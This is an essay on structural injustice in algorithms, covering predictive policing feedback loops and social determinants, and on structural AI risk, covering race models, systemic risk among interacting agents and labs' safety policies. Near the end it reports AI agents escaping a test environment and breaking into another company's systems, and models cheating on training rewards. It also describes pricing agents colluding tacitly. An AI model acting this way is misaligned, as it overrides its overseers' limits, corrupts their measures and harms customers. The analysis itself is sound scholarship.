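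The long run may be very long. On a rough calculation that ignores chance, if B started with 40 incidents to A's 60, it would catch up only after about 6,800 new incidents, which would take some 65,000 patrols. Until then, A would keep getting most of the police because of its old record, although it has less crime. So with rates this close, the slow correction of the original error matters more in practice than the proof.

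The model concentrates patrols in one district sooner when the districts' crime rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues ran it with figures that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had compiled on drug crime in Oakland, California. The district with the most recorded incidents had 609, and another, chosen at random, had 7. Estimates of actual drug use, based on public health data, were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. By those estimates, the first district should get 61 per cent of the patrols. Based on recorded incidents alone, it would get 99 per cent, and in simulations over 1,000 days the model moved to sending every patrol there.

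Residents' reports reduce the problem, since people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. When Ensign and colleagues gave equal weight to these reports and to crimes found by patrols, the error shrank but did not disappear. With the Oakland figures, their formula gives the first district about 66 per cent of the patrols, when the correct share is 61. The model's most alarming result, runaway feedback, therefore depends on a record made up only of what patrols find. That assumption probably fits drug offences better than burglary.

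Ensign and colleagues also propose a repair, in which the department discards incidents from a district in proportion to how often the police go there. If the record is split 60 to 40 between districts A and B, the department would keep 40 per cent of the incidents its patrols find in A and 60 per cent of those they find in B. Because 0.6 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × 0.6, the two districts then add to the record at the same rate, and their shares move towards 50 per cent each. The repair also worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial program, where it required changing only the input data. But the calculations assume that police find crime, and residents report it, at its true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues say that considerable evidence contradicts this assumption and that the repair might fail without it. Their results also come from a model and simulations, not from the records of a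 police department that adopted such a program.

### Measuring the surroundings

In both cases the trouble began outside the program, in conditions that some researchers now want to measure directly. In the position paper *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2026, first released in 2025), Tang, London and colleagues argue that fairness research has concentrated on personal characteristics such as race and sex. They want it to examine social determinants as well, which are measurable features of places, institutions or policies, such as school funding per pupil. A zip code doesn't count because it is only a postal label and can't itself be improved, though a government can improve the schools or the air within it.

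Researchers often leave such variables out. Adult, a common dataset for testing fairness methods, contains no addresses. In 2023 census data from California, Tang and colleagues found that black women had a median income of $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. A comparison by race and sex alone would put all these women in one group. But the figures don't show that the areas caused the difference. Women who earn more can afford to move, and the deprivation index ranks areas by socio-economic disadvantage, so an area counts as deprived partly because its residents are poor.

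Tang and colleagues studied the records of about 45,000 breast-screening patients in one American health system from 2012 to 2022. White women in poor areas had their first screening more than three years later, on average, than white women in rich areas, although the same official screening guideline applied to both groups. The gap in the medians was nearly five years. In a simulation of 10,000 screenings in the poor area, giving women there the rich area's screening ages raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461, or about 7 per cent. Tang and colleagues warn that the simulation leaves out genetic and other influences and does not support causal claims.

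The paper also warns against correcting for race alone. In its model of admissions, a selective college reserves places for minority applicants. A non-minority applicant from a poor region went to the same weak schools as her minority neighbours, but she must compete with better-prepared applicants from the rich region for fewer places. This harm becomes more likely as the gap between the regions narrows. The model assumes that race has no effect on preparation within a region, which excludes discrimination inside a school. So the model shows a possible side effect of quotas, but not how common it is.

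Tang and colleagues argue against treating a deprived area as one more group and applying the usual measures to it. They say those measures aim to remove the effect of group membership from a prediction, whereas researchers measure an area's deprivation to find out what needs to change there. The screening records in their study come from ordinary care rather than an AI system, so they show what a model could learn from such data, but not what a deployed model has done. Obermeyer and colleagues, by contrast, studied an algorithm that hospitals were using.

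### If the system only reports the world

Defenders may say that such systems only describe the world. On this view, if some neighbourhoods have more crime, a program that predicts more crime there is right, and any complaint should be about the history that led to the higher crime.

The two main cases give a partial answer, because the systems in them described the world inaccurately. One used cost as a measure of illness, and the other used recorded crime as a measure of crime. Lin and Chen add that the slogan "garbage in, garbage out" understates designers' responsibility. Designers decide what the program should predict, what information it gets and what counts as success. For example, one score predicts whether a woman who has had a caesarean can give birth vaginally next time. Because its designers included race as an input, black and Hispanic women get lower scores. The correlation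 between race and vaginal birth after a caesarean is real, but its cause is unclear and may be unequal medical care, so another program that uses the scores could reproduce the effects of that care.

This answer does not work when a prediction is accurate. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) examine such a case in *Evidence Without Injustice*. They cite an estimate that violent crime is on average five times as high in black neighbourhoods of the United States as in white ones, and they compare two ways of sending out police. One program predicts crime from historical data. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city and sends officers to a violent crime after someone reports it. Both send police to the same neighbourhoods and expose innocent residents there to more mistaken stops. The first still seems less fair to Loi and colleagues, who argue that the usual fairness measures can't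 explain why.

They explain this with a test of what makes the evidence informative. The first step is to identify the mechanism that connects the evidence to the outcome. If that mechanism is part of a structural injustice, the second step is to ask whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without it. A camera would still record an assault in a just society. Past crime in a neighbourhood predicts future crime largely because of a chain that runs from redlining (the practice of denying mortgages in black districts) through segregation, disinvestment and poor schools to concentrated poverty. Loi and colleagues think the prediction would probably fail without that chain. Some uses of crime data would still pass the test, since pickpockets would work busy railway stations in a just society too.

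Failing the test is a reason for caution when the police or courts want to use the evidence to punish, but a reason in favour of using it when the aim is to help. If patients with unstable housing do badly on a scarce drug because they cannot store it or get to appointments, a hospital should use that prediction to offer them transport and help with housing, not to refuse them the drug. Similarly, a city could use crime data that could justify more police stops to decide where to put street lights. So the defender may be right that the prediction is accurate, but its accuracy does not determine what anyone may do with it.

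In reply to the objection that nobody knows what a just society would look like, Loi and colleagues argue that reasonable confidence is enough. They think we can be fairly sure that eyewitnesses would still be useful in such a society and that zip codes would be much less informative to lenders. This reply is convincing for these examples, but less so for criminal records. People disagree about whether past offences predict new ones because of unjust conditions or for other reasons, and Loi and colleagues make their verdict depend on the answer.

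The test also misses the problem with the health-care algorithm. In a just society, hospitals would spend the same on equally ill patients, so cost would be a better guide to need than it is now. Cost therefore passes the test, although its use pushed black patients down the queue. The test identifies evidence that is accurate because of injustice, but not evidence that injustice has made inaccurate. Identifying the second kind requires comparing the scores with how ill people are, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

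### Is AI part of the structure?

AI might itself be part of an unjust structure, rather than something people put into one. Himmelreich and Lim leave open whether AI belongs to what John Rawls called the basic structure of society, the main political, economic and social institutions that together shape people's prospects. Rawls thought that principles of justice apply first to these institutions. If AI is only a tool, existing principles for hospitals and courts cover its use there, but if it belongs to the basic structure, it raises its own questions of justice, as the tax system does.

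Philosophers have argued for widening the list before. Rawls paid little attention to the family, and the philosopher Susan Okin argued that it belongs in the basic structure because the division of work at home limits what women can do elsewhere. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar case for AI. He thinks that the basic structure consists of systems in which people and technology work together, and that AI increasingly shapes how these systems operate. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, writes that algorithms have begun to function more like institutions than technical instruments. However, he uses "structural" mainly for networks and rankings, not in Young's sense.

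Young's idea of structure is broad enough to include roads and buildings, so it is hard to see how it could exclude AI. Rawls's idea is narrower, covering only what deeply affects people's lives. A hospital's risk score comes close to meeting that standard, since it works much like a rule about who gets care and patients can't opt out. The case is stronger when many employers use the same model. A film recommendation does not seem to qualify, because anyone can ignore it.

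Whether AI shapes the basic structure of society affects what private firms owe the public. Many people think that duties of distributive justice fall on the state, not companies. Gabriel argues that where AI shapes the basic structure, it must meet a standard of public justification. If he is right, a firm that sells hospitals a risk score needs a justification that patients could accept, which is more than we ask of a firm that sells hospitals bed linen.

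## How competition produces AI risk without a wrongdoer

Researchers in AI safety also began by looking for a fault close to the harm, and they sorted most risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse covers people who use AI to do harm, for instance by faking a video of a politician. Accidents cover systems that do something their makers didn't intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this division leaves out a great deal, because both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then focuses on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous tools and punishment for culprits.

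### What made the slope so steep

Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the European railway system before the First World War as an example of a longer causal chain. Timetables interlocked so closely that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but no one had to misuse them for this to happen, and the trains ran as their builders intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

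Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how AI changes the situations people are in. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state might fear losing its weapons in a first strike and feel pressure to use them early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons, but AI would still have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They describe a similar worry about cyber operations, where AI may help attackers more than defenders, giving states more reason to break into each other's networks in advance. They also mention monopoly, which could follow if AI gives large companies a growing advantage over small ones.

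They also ask how existing situations affect the people who build AI. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they were afraid an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

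Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people working in AI policy to recruit social scientists and historians to help them understand such pressures. These scholars study how bad outcomes, "from climate change to segregation to war", come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. Segregation is a central topic for scholars of structural injustice, so the proposal covered them as well as scholars of war. But most of the article's examples involve competition, and it mentions accidental algorithmic bias as a risk that a single company or country can suitably handle. This is only partly true of the hospital algorithm in the previous section, since no single company could have corrected the unequal spending behind it.

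### Changing one agent's behaviour

Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate structure from agency with the single-agent counterfactual, which means considering how much a risk would fall if one agent were different. In cases of misuse, the danger would be much lower if a malicious person had different motives or less access. In accidents, it would be much lower if an engineer were more careful. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations, changing one agent would leave the level of risk much the same.

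Google DeepMind has turned this test into a definition of structural risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-wrote, sets out the company's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It distinguishes four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment (the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that come from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's conduct would not have been enough to prevent them, and neither would better alignment or safety controls in a single system.

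The older version concerns the level of risk, while the newer one concerns a particular harm. Stopping one skier may prevent today's avalanche and still leave the slope as dangerous as before. Similarly, an engineer who insisted on keeping Uber's emergency brake on might have saved the pedestrian's life, so the crash doesn't seem to meet DeepMind's definition. It can still illustrate structural risk in the 2019 sense, because companies under the same pressure would have kept cutting corners somewhere. The older version seems more useful here. Most disasters have some trigger that one person could have removed, so a strict reading of the newer definition would exclude many of the cases that motivated the concept.

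Later in the paper, Shah and colleagues describe structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and that develop slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. Their examples include AI companions that draw people away from real relationships, growing inequality that makes democracy harder to run, and a gradual loss of human control. A blackout that spread between AI systems in minutes could fit the earlier description but would happen too quickly to fit this one.

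Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their technical strategy. They think these risks often need separate approaches, and that an AI developer can do much less about them because they often call for new norms or institutions. People may also disagree about what would count as a solution, which makes that partly a political question. Shah and colleagues add that better alignment techniques would still help, since a regulator can require a model to behave a certain way only if developers know how to train it to.

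It is sensible for a technical paper to set some risks aside, but those risks affect the ones it addresses. Shah and colleagues warn that competitive pressure could cause a race to the bottom on safety unless the industry agrees on standards. They also think severe harm from AI mistakes is most plausible in a few settings, including military ones, where competition could lead people to deploy AI despite the danger. Their safeguards will only work if developers use them, which depends partly on pressures that the strategy doesn't cover.

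### A perspective or a class of risks

Clarke and Whittlestone argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structural risk is primarily a perspective rather than a separate class of risk. This perspective involves looking for incentives that make even competent, well-intentioned people more likely to do something harmful. It can be applied to accidents and misuse. For example, a company might publish a model for prestige, and a propagandist might then use it to spread lies. This would be misuse with a structural cause.

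If Clarke and Whittlestone are right, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the total risk from AI is structural. Suppose thieves have a 10 per cent chance of stealing a dangerous model. Better security by itself would cut the chance to 4 per cent, and ending the competition that led the company to skimp on security would by itself cut it to 3 per cent. These reductions of six and seven percentage points add up to more than the original ten because the two changes partly remove the same risk, so they can't be shares of a whole. Clarke and Whittlestone would ask instead how important structural causes are for a given risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

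They do think two narrower groups of risks are worth naming, which match the two questions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash. The second is risks that don't look like AI risks but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. Both groups can include misuse and accidents, but some cases in each involve no malice or incompetence. For example, competent and well-meaning companies might hand more and more control to AI systems because they could not otherwise stay in business.

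Many writers nevertheless treat structural risk as its own class. Justin, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that structural risks may turn out to be the most important. He points out that the economist William Stanley Jevons worried about Britain running out of coal and so never considered what would happen if people kept burning it. Worrying about misuse and misalignment could be a similar mistake. This is a good reason to look further ahead, but it doesn't support ranking structural risks first, since the incentives that create them might also cause misuse and misalignment.

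Official and industry lists are more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a category of "systemic risks" from widespread deployment, next to misuse and malfunctions, and says that the three can overlap. Shah and colleagues likewise say that their four areas are not a categorisation. But *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of tools that let AI systems act on other software, describes the structural risks of AI agents as mostly theoretical and not yet realised. That could be fair for the risk the study considers, which comes from very large numbers of agents replacing human operators. It would be wrong about structural causes in general, since the 2018 Uber crash had them.

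A structural perspective can also make people too forgiving. In the discussion below Clarke and Whittlestone's post, a commenter objects to calling the Uber crash an accident. The commenter argues that the engineers must have realised their decision would probably make the car less safe, and that they put looking good first, perhaps because they feared for their jobs. The discussion also mentions that lawyers distinguish intended harm from recklessness, where someone knows there is a chance of harm, and negligence, where someone ought to have known. Recklessness seems at least arguable on the facts that Zwetsloot and Dafoe report. Pressure explains why the engineers took the risk, but it doesn't show that they were blameless.

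In the same exchange, one of the post's authors says that the distinction between the two groups now seems mostly a confusing abstraction, and that it is enough to remember that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often through a mixture of all three. This is good advice for analysing a single disaster, but it is less helpful for deciding whether incentives alone could lead careful people into one. A mathematical model can at least make that question precise.

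### A race between careful teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of race dynamics, meaning competition that rewards speed over precaution. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

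A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

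Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. Now one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of losing to a rival with the same safety level, is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

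s = μ/(ne),

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent probability of disaster, and four teams choose 0.25, which gives 75 per cent. Extra teams increase the danger because a team suffers from its own lower safety only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals. The benefit of lowering safety by ε, an extra ε/μ chance of winning, doesn't shrink in the same way.

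Both teams in a two-team race want a safe AI, and neither is careless by temperament, but they face a collective action problem. If both kept complete safety, each would have a 50 per cent chance of building a working AI, compared with 25 per cent in equilibrium. But complete safety is unstable, because a team that lowered its safety level to 0.9 while its rival stayed at 1 would win the race 59.5 per cent of the time and build a working AI nearly 54 per cent of the time.

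Armstrong and colleagues don't calculate what happens if only one team takes more care, but the answer follows from their assumptions. Suppose four teams each have a safety level of 0.25 and one of them switches to complete safety. That team almost never wins. If the others don't change, the risk of disaster falls only from 75 to 74.9 per cent. If they notice and adjust, they behave much like teams in a three-team race, and the risk falls to about 67 per cent.

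The claim that one agent's behaviour hardly changes the risk fits a crowded race much better than a race between two teams. If one of two teams switches to complete safety and its rival stays at a safety level of 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 50 to about 44 per cent. But if the rival can see the switch and trust it, the rival no longer has to give up as much safety to win. Its best safety level rises to about 0.82, and the risk falls to 12 per cent. The team that switched first also benefits, because its chance of building a working AI rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

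### What the teams know about each other

The paper's most surprising finding is that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk rises to 67 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for four, whether each team knows only its own capability or every team's. When capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but only by cutting its precautions until the runner-up has no reason to try to overtake it. At e = 1, its safety level ends up equal to its lead, so it can be careful when it is far ahead, but a close race is very dangerous. Two teams are one third apart on average, so the winner's average safety level is one third.

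When enmity is low and skill matters little, public information can be safer than private information. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The figures also depend heavily on enmity. If e is 0.5 instead of 1, teams choose complete safety in a race between two and a safety level of 0.5 in a race between four, so the risk with two teams drops from 50 per cent to zero. Enmity is an attitude, and changing it in every team at once can remove the danger, so the model only partly supports the idea that structural risk persists whatever people want. At e = 1, a team regards a disaster as no worse than losing, which is a strange preference for anyone who expects to live through the disaster. The model also leaves out the public, who would suffer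 too.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes Armstrong and colleagues' model as a static game, meaning that the teams choose once and the race ends. The teams can't watch each other, catch up or punish a rival who breaks a promise. Armstrong and colleagues suggest adding gradual change, uncertain information and different levels of enmity to the model.

### Later models of the race

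*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep choosing how fast to advance while safety improves at a steady rate. If the leading firm advances further than is safe, the firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would hit both. Racing is the only equilibrium when the danger, the speed of safety progress and the firms' current earnings are all low, and pacing (holding back so that safety can keep up) is the only one when they are all high. In between, either can happen. This middle case resembles Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters do well as long as they trust one another, while the case where all three are low is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

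Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them. Their result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because information about rivals has different uses in the two kinds of race. In a race that happens once, a team can use it to judge how many corners it must cut to win. In a continuing race, each firm can also use it to check whether the other is holding back. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that such information has two opposing effects even among states racing for a military technology, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 result is therefore a poor basis for a general rule in favour of secrecy.

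Others doubt that racing is always the best reply to a rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between states and finds that a lagging state doesn't use a risky technology before catching up with the leader if the two are only moderately hostile or if the lagging state is not very capable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing raises various risks, that advocates may overestimate what the winner gains, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, states that race because they think they have no choice may be mistaken about their own interests. Better arguments could then help, unlike in a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

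Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two pressures on competing labs. A catastrophe would hit every lab, so each lab counts only part of the danger that its own speed adds. Each lab also improves its chance of leading the market by arriving before the others. In the model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by at least

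Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much a lab loses by waiting a month for its reward), κ is the effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 7.5 per cent and π at one half, the threshold is about 8.3 per cent a month. A rule that bound all three labs would lower the threshold to r, 0.25 per cent, because no lab falls behind when all of them share the same delay.

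In this example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the risk is 6 per cent. If only one lab slows to the common pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets κ so that the labs in the model race at that speed. The exercise shows how strong the contest for the market would have to be, given the other assumptions, for labs to race that hard. The numbers are not forecasts, and the exercise can't show that real labs behave this way.

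Gan also finds that the labs would slow to the common pace if each immediately published everything it learned about increasing capability, because no lab could then get ahead. This openness differs from that in the 2013 model, where teams learn how good their rivals are but not how to match them. Gan adds that in practice labs often publish late or leave things out, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

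### People in a laboratory race

These models assume that the players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

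The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and a separate measure of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 players, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's last move. Other things being equal, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

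The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was only barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis controlled for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates point slightly the other way. Everyone in the experiment was in a race, so it can't show how people would have behaved without one. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas the race models depend on a disaster that hits everyone. The experiment does suggest that people copy a rival's recklessness quite readily, which would help start a race.

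### When AI systems interact

A race can lead people towards a danger they can see, but structural risk can also come from the way the parts of a system affect one another, even when nobody is competing or foresees the danger. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) connects the two ideas by tracing structural risks to interactions within a system, including the rules that shape people's incentives. It draws on research on complex systems, whose overall behaviour is often hard to predict from their parts.

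*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) draws on the study of banking crises. In finance, a systemic risk is a risk that the whole system will break down, not just one bank. In the bank runs of the 1930s, local failures set off others in a cascade. Cascades are more likely when the parts of a system are tightly coupled, as in the plants that Perrow studied.

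An AI model can create such a risk simply by being widely used. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different diagnostic model, and each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in 10^20. If all ten hospitals use the same model, the chance is one in a hundred. Each hospital's risk and the average number of failures are the same in both cases, but when a shared model fails, there may be no unaffected hospital to send patients to.

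Separate models can also fail together. Hacker and colleagues describe herding, in which different institutions' models react alike because they have similar training data or designs. If several trading systems sell when prices fall by a certain amount, their sales push prices down further and may cause other systems to sell. Each system might have passed every test its owner gave it, because testing one system alone doesn't show what happens when the others sell too.

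The remaining levels in their framework involve AI built into large platforms or public institutions. A recommendation system that promotes whatever holds people's attention can narrow what they see, and a policing program can build old biases into decisions about where to send officers. The policing example is the same feedback loop described in the previous section. Kasirzadeh has written about both structural injustice and systemic risk.

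Hacker and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for presuming that a general-purpose model can pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold could cover a large model that few people depend on and miss a small one used throughout a country's infrastructure. They argue that researchers in finance look at how institutions affect one another as well as how powerful each one is.

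Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, concentrate on AI agents, programs that act with some independence and communicate with each other. In one of their two scenarios, agents manage and trade power in an electricity grid, and they warn that a mistake there could cause a widespread blackout. They also consider herding and tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. An agent could learn to do this by trial and error. If it finds that rivals match each of its price cuts with their own, it may stop cutting, and so may the others. This can happen without anyone telling the agents to cheat customers, and without any conversation between them that a competition authority could find.

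Agents that each behave well can therefore behave badly as a group. As a rough example, 100,000 home batteries might each have an agent that starts charging as soon as power is cheap. At four kilowatts each, they would add 400 megawatts of demand at once, about the output of a medium-sized power station. Unplugging any one battery would make no noticeable difference, so this case easily passes the single-agent counterfactual.

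The shared hospital model is harder to classify. Its developer could have prevented the failure by fixing one system, so by DeepMind's definition the harm isn't structural. But if all the hospitals switched to another company's model, they would be just as exposed to a fault in that one, because the level of risk depends on how many of them share a model. Cascades generally work like this. One repair may prevent a particular blackout, but it leaves in place the tight coupling that let the fault spread.

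There is still little evidence for these risks among AI agents. Darius and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and build their cases from scenarios and existing literature rather than records of actual grid failures. They acknowledge a large overlap with earlier work on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues, and say research on the systemic side is just beginning. Bank runs are evidence that cascades happen, but not of how often AI agents will cause them.

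Competition can also produce the tight coupling that makes cascades possible. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who said that the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Human decisions slow a weapon's response, so each side has a reason to remove them if it believes the other will. Both would then have weapons that react to each other faster than any officer could intervene.

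## Whether AI developers behave as the race account predicts

We can compare the race models, which describe imaginary firms, with what real developers do. Developers publish safety policies, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work for safety reasons. If the race account is right, firms should take fewer precautions when rivals are close. They should rarely hold back alone, and then only briefly or on condition that their rivals hold back too.

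Firms may still pause under the race account. Gan's racing labs accept another month of delay if it reduces the danger by at least about 8.3 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent under a common rule. Suppose a month of urgent repairs would cut the danger by 20 per cent, and a second month, spent on checks, would cut it by another 5 per cent. A racing lab would stop for one month, but under the common rule it would stop for two. A short pause therefore fits the account quite well, but a long and costly one while a close rival kept working would count against it.

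### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm until the company has measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied whether or not other developers did the same.

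The company replaced it with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could do the work of large research teams, for instance, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, extensive logging and outside review, but says it cannot guarantee on its own how safe such advanced AI will be.

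An appendix lists two cases in which Anthropic will still delay. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. Anthropic does not promise in the appendix to delay when a careless rival is close behind, the situation the race models describe.

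The rule about a lead closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with public capabilities, in which the winner can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic's promise is less exact, but it also applies only while the company has a lead.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This claim is stronger than the 2013 model supports, because one team's caution still reduces the risk in that model, if only slightly in a crowded race. A pause would make the world less safe only if the firm that paused were more careful than the firms that overtook it.

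Suppose three firms are equally likely to finish first. One would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it won, and each of the others would have a 50 per cent chance. The overall risk is 40 per cent. If the careful firm drops out and the others don't change, the risk rises to 50 per cent. The careful firm's argument for staying in the race works in this example, but all three firms might believe they are the careful one and use the same argument.

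Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. So it weakened its promise because it expected competitive pressure, not because a rival had already forced it to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

People disagree about how firm the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. A critic replying on the forum LessWrong recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Both versions fit the race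 account, since the promise either depended on rivals from the start or came to depend on them later.

OpenAI has a similar document, the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a clause added in April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

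The clause is weaker evidence for the race account than Anthropic's change is, because it applies only after a rival has released something dangerous. Its future is also unclear, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

The account also predicts that firms will spend less time on testing as the race tightens. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. But the revised framework also relies more on automated tests, which take less time, so shorter reviews aren't necessarily less careful. To find out whether they are, we would need to know which tests OpenAI had dropped and what the remaining ones missed.

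### What Anthropic held back before the summer

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. Most known pauses came after these disclosures, but developers had already shown some restraint.

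Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes problems with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks in specially built environments and gets rewards for success. Some environments let a model earn the reward by cheating. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after finding signs of such cheating. By spring, it was building environments faster than it could check them, and in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than a tenth of the environments in use and put them back only after fixing them.

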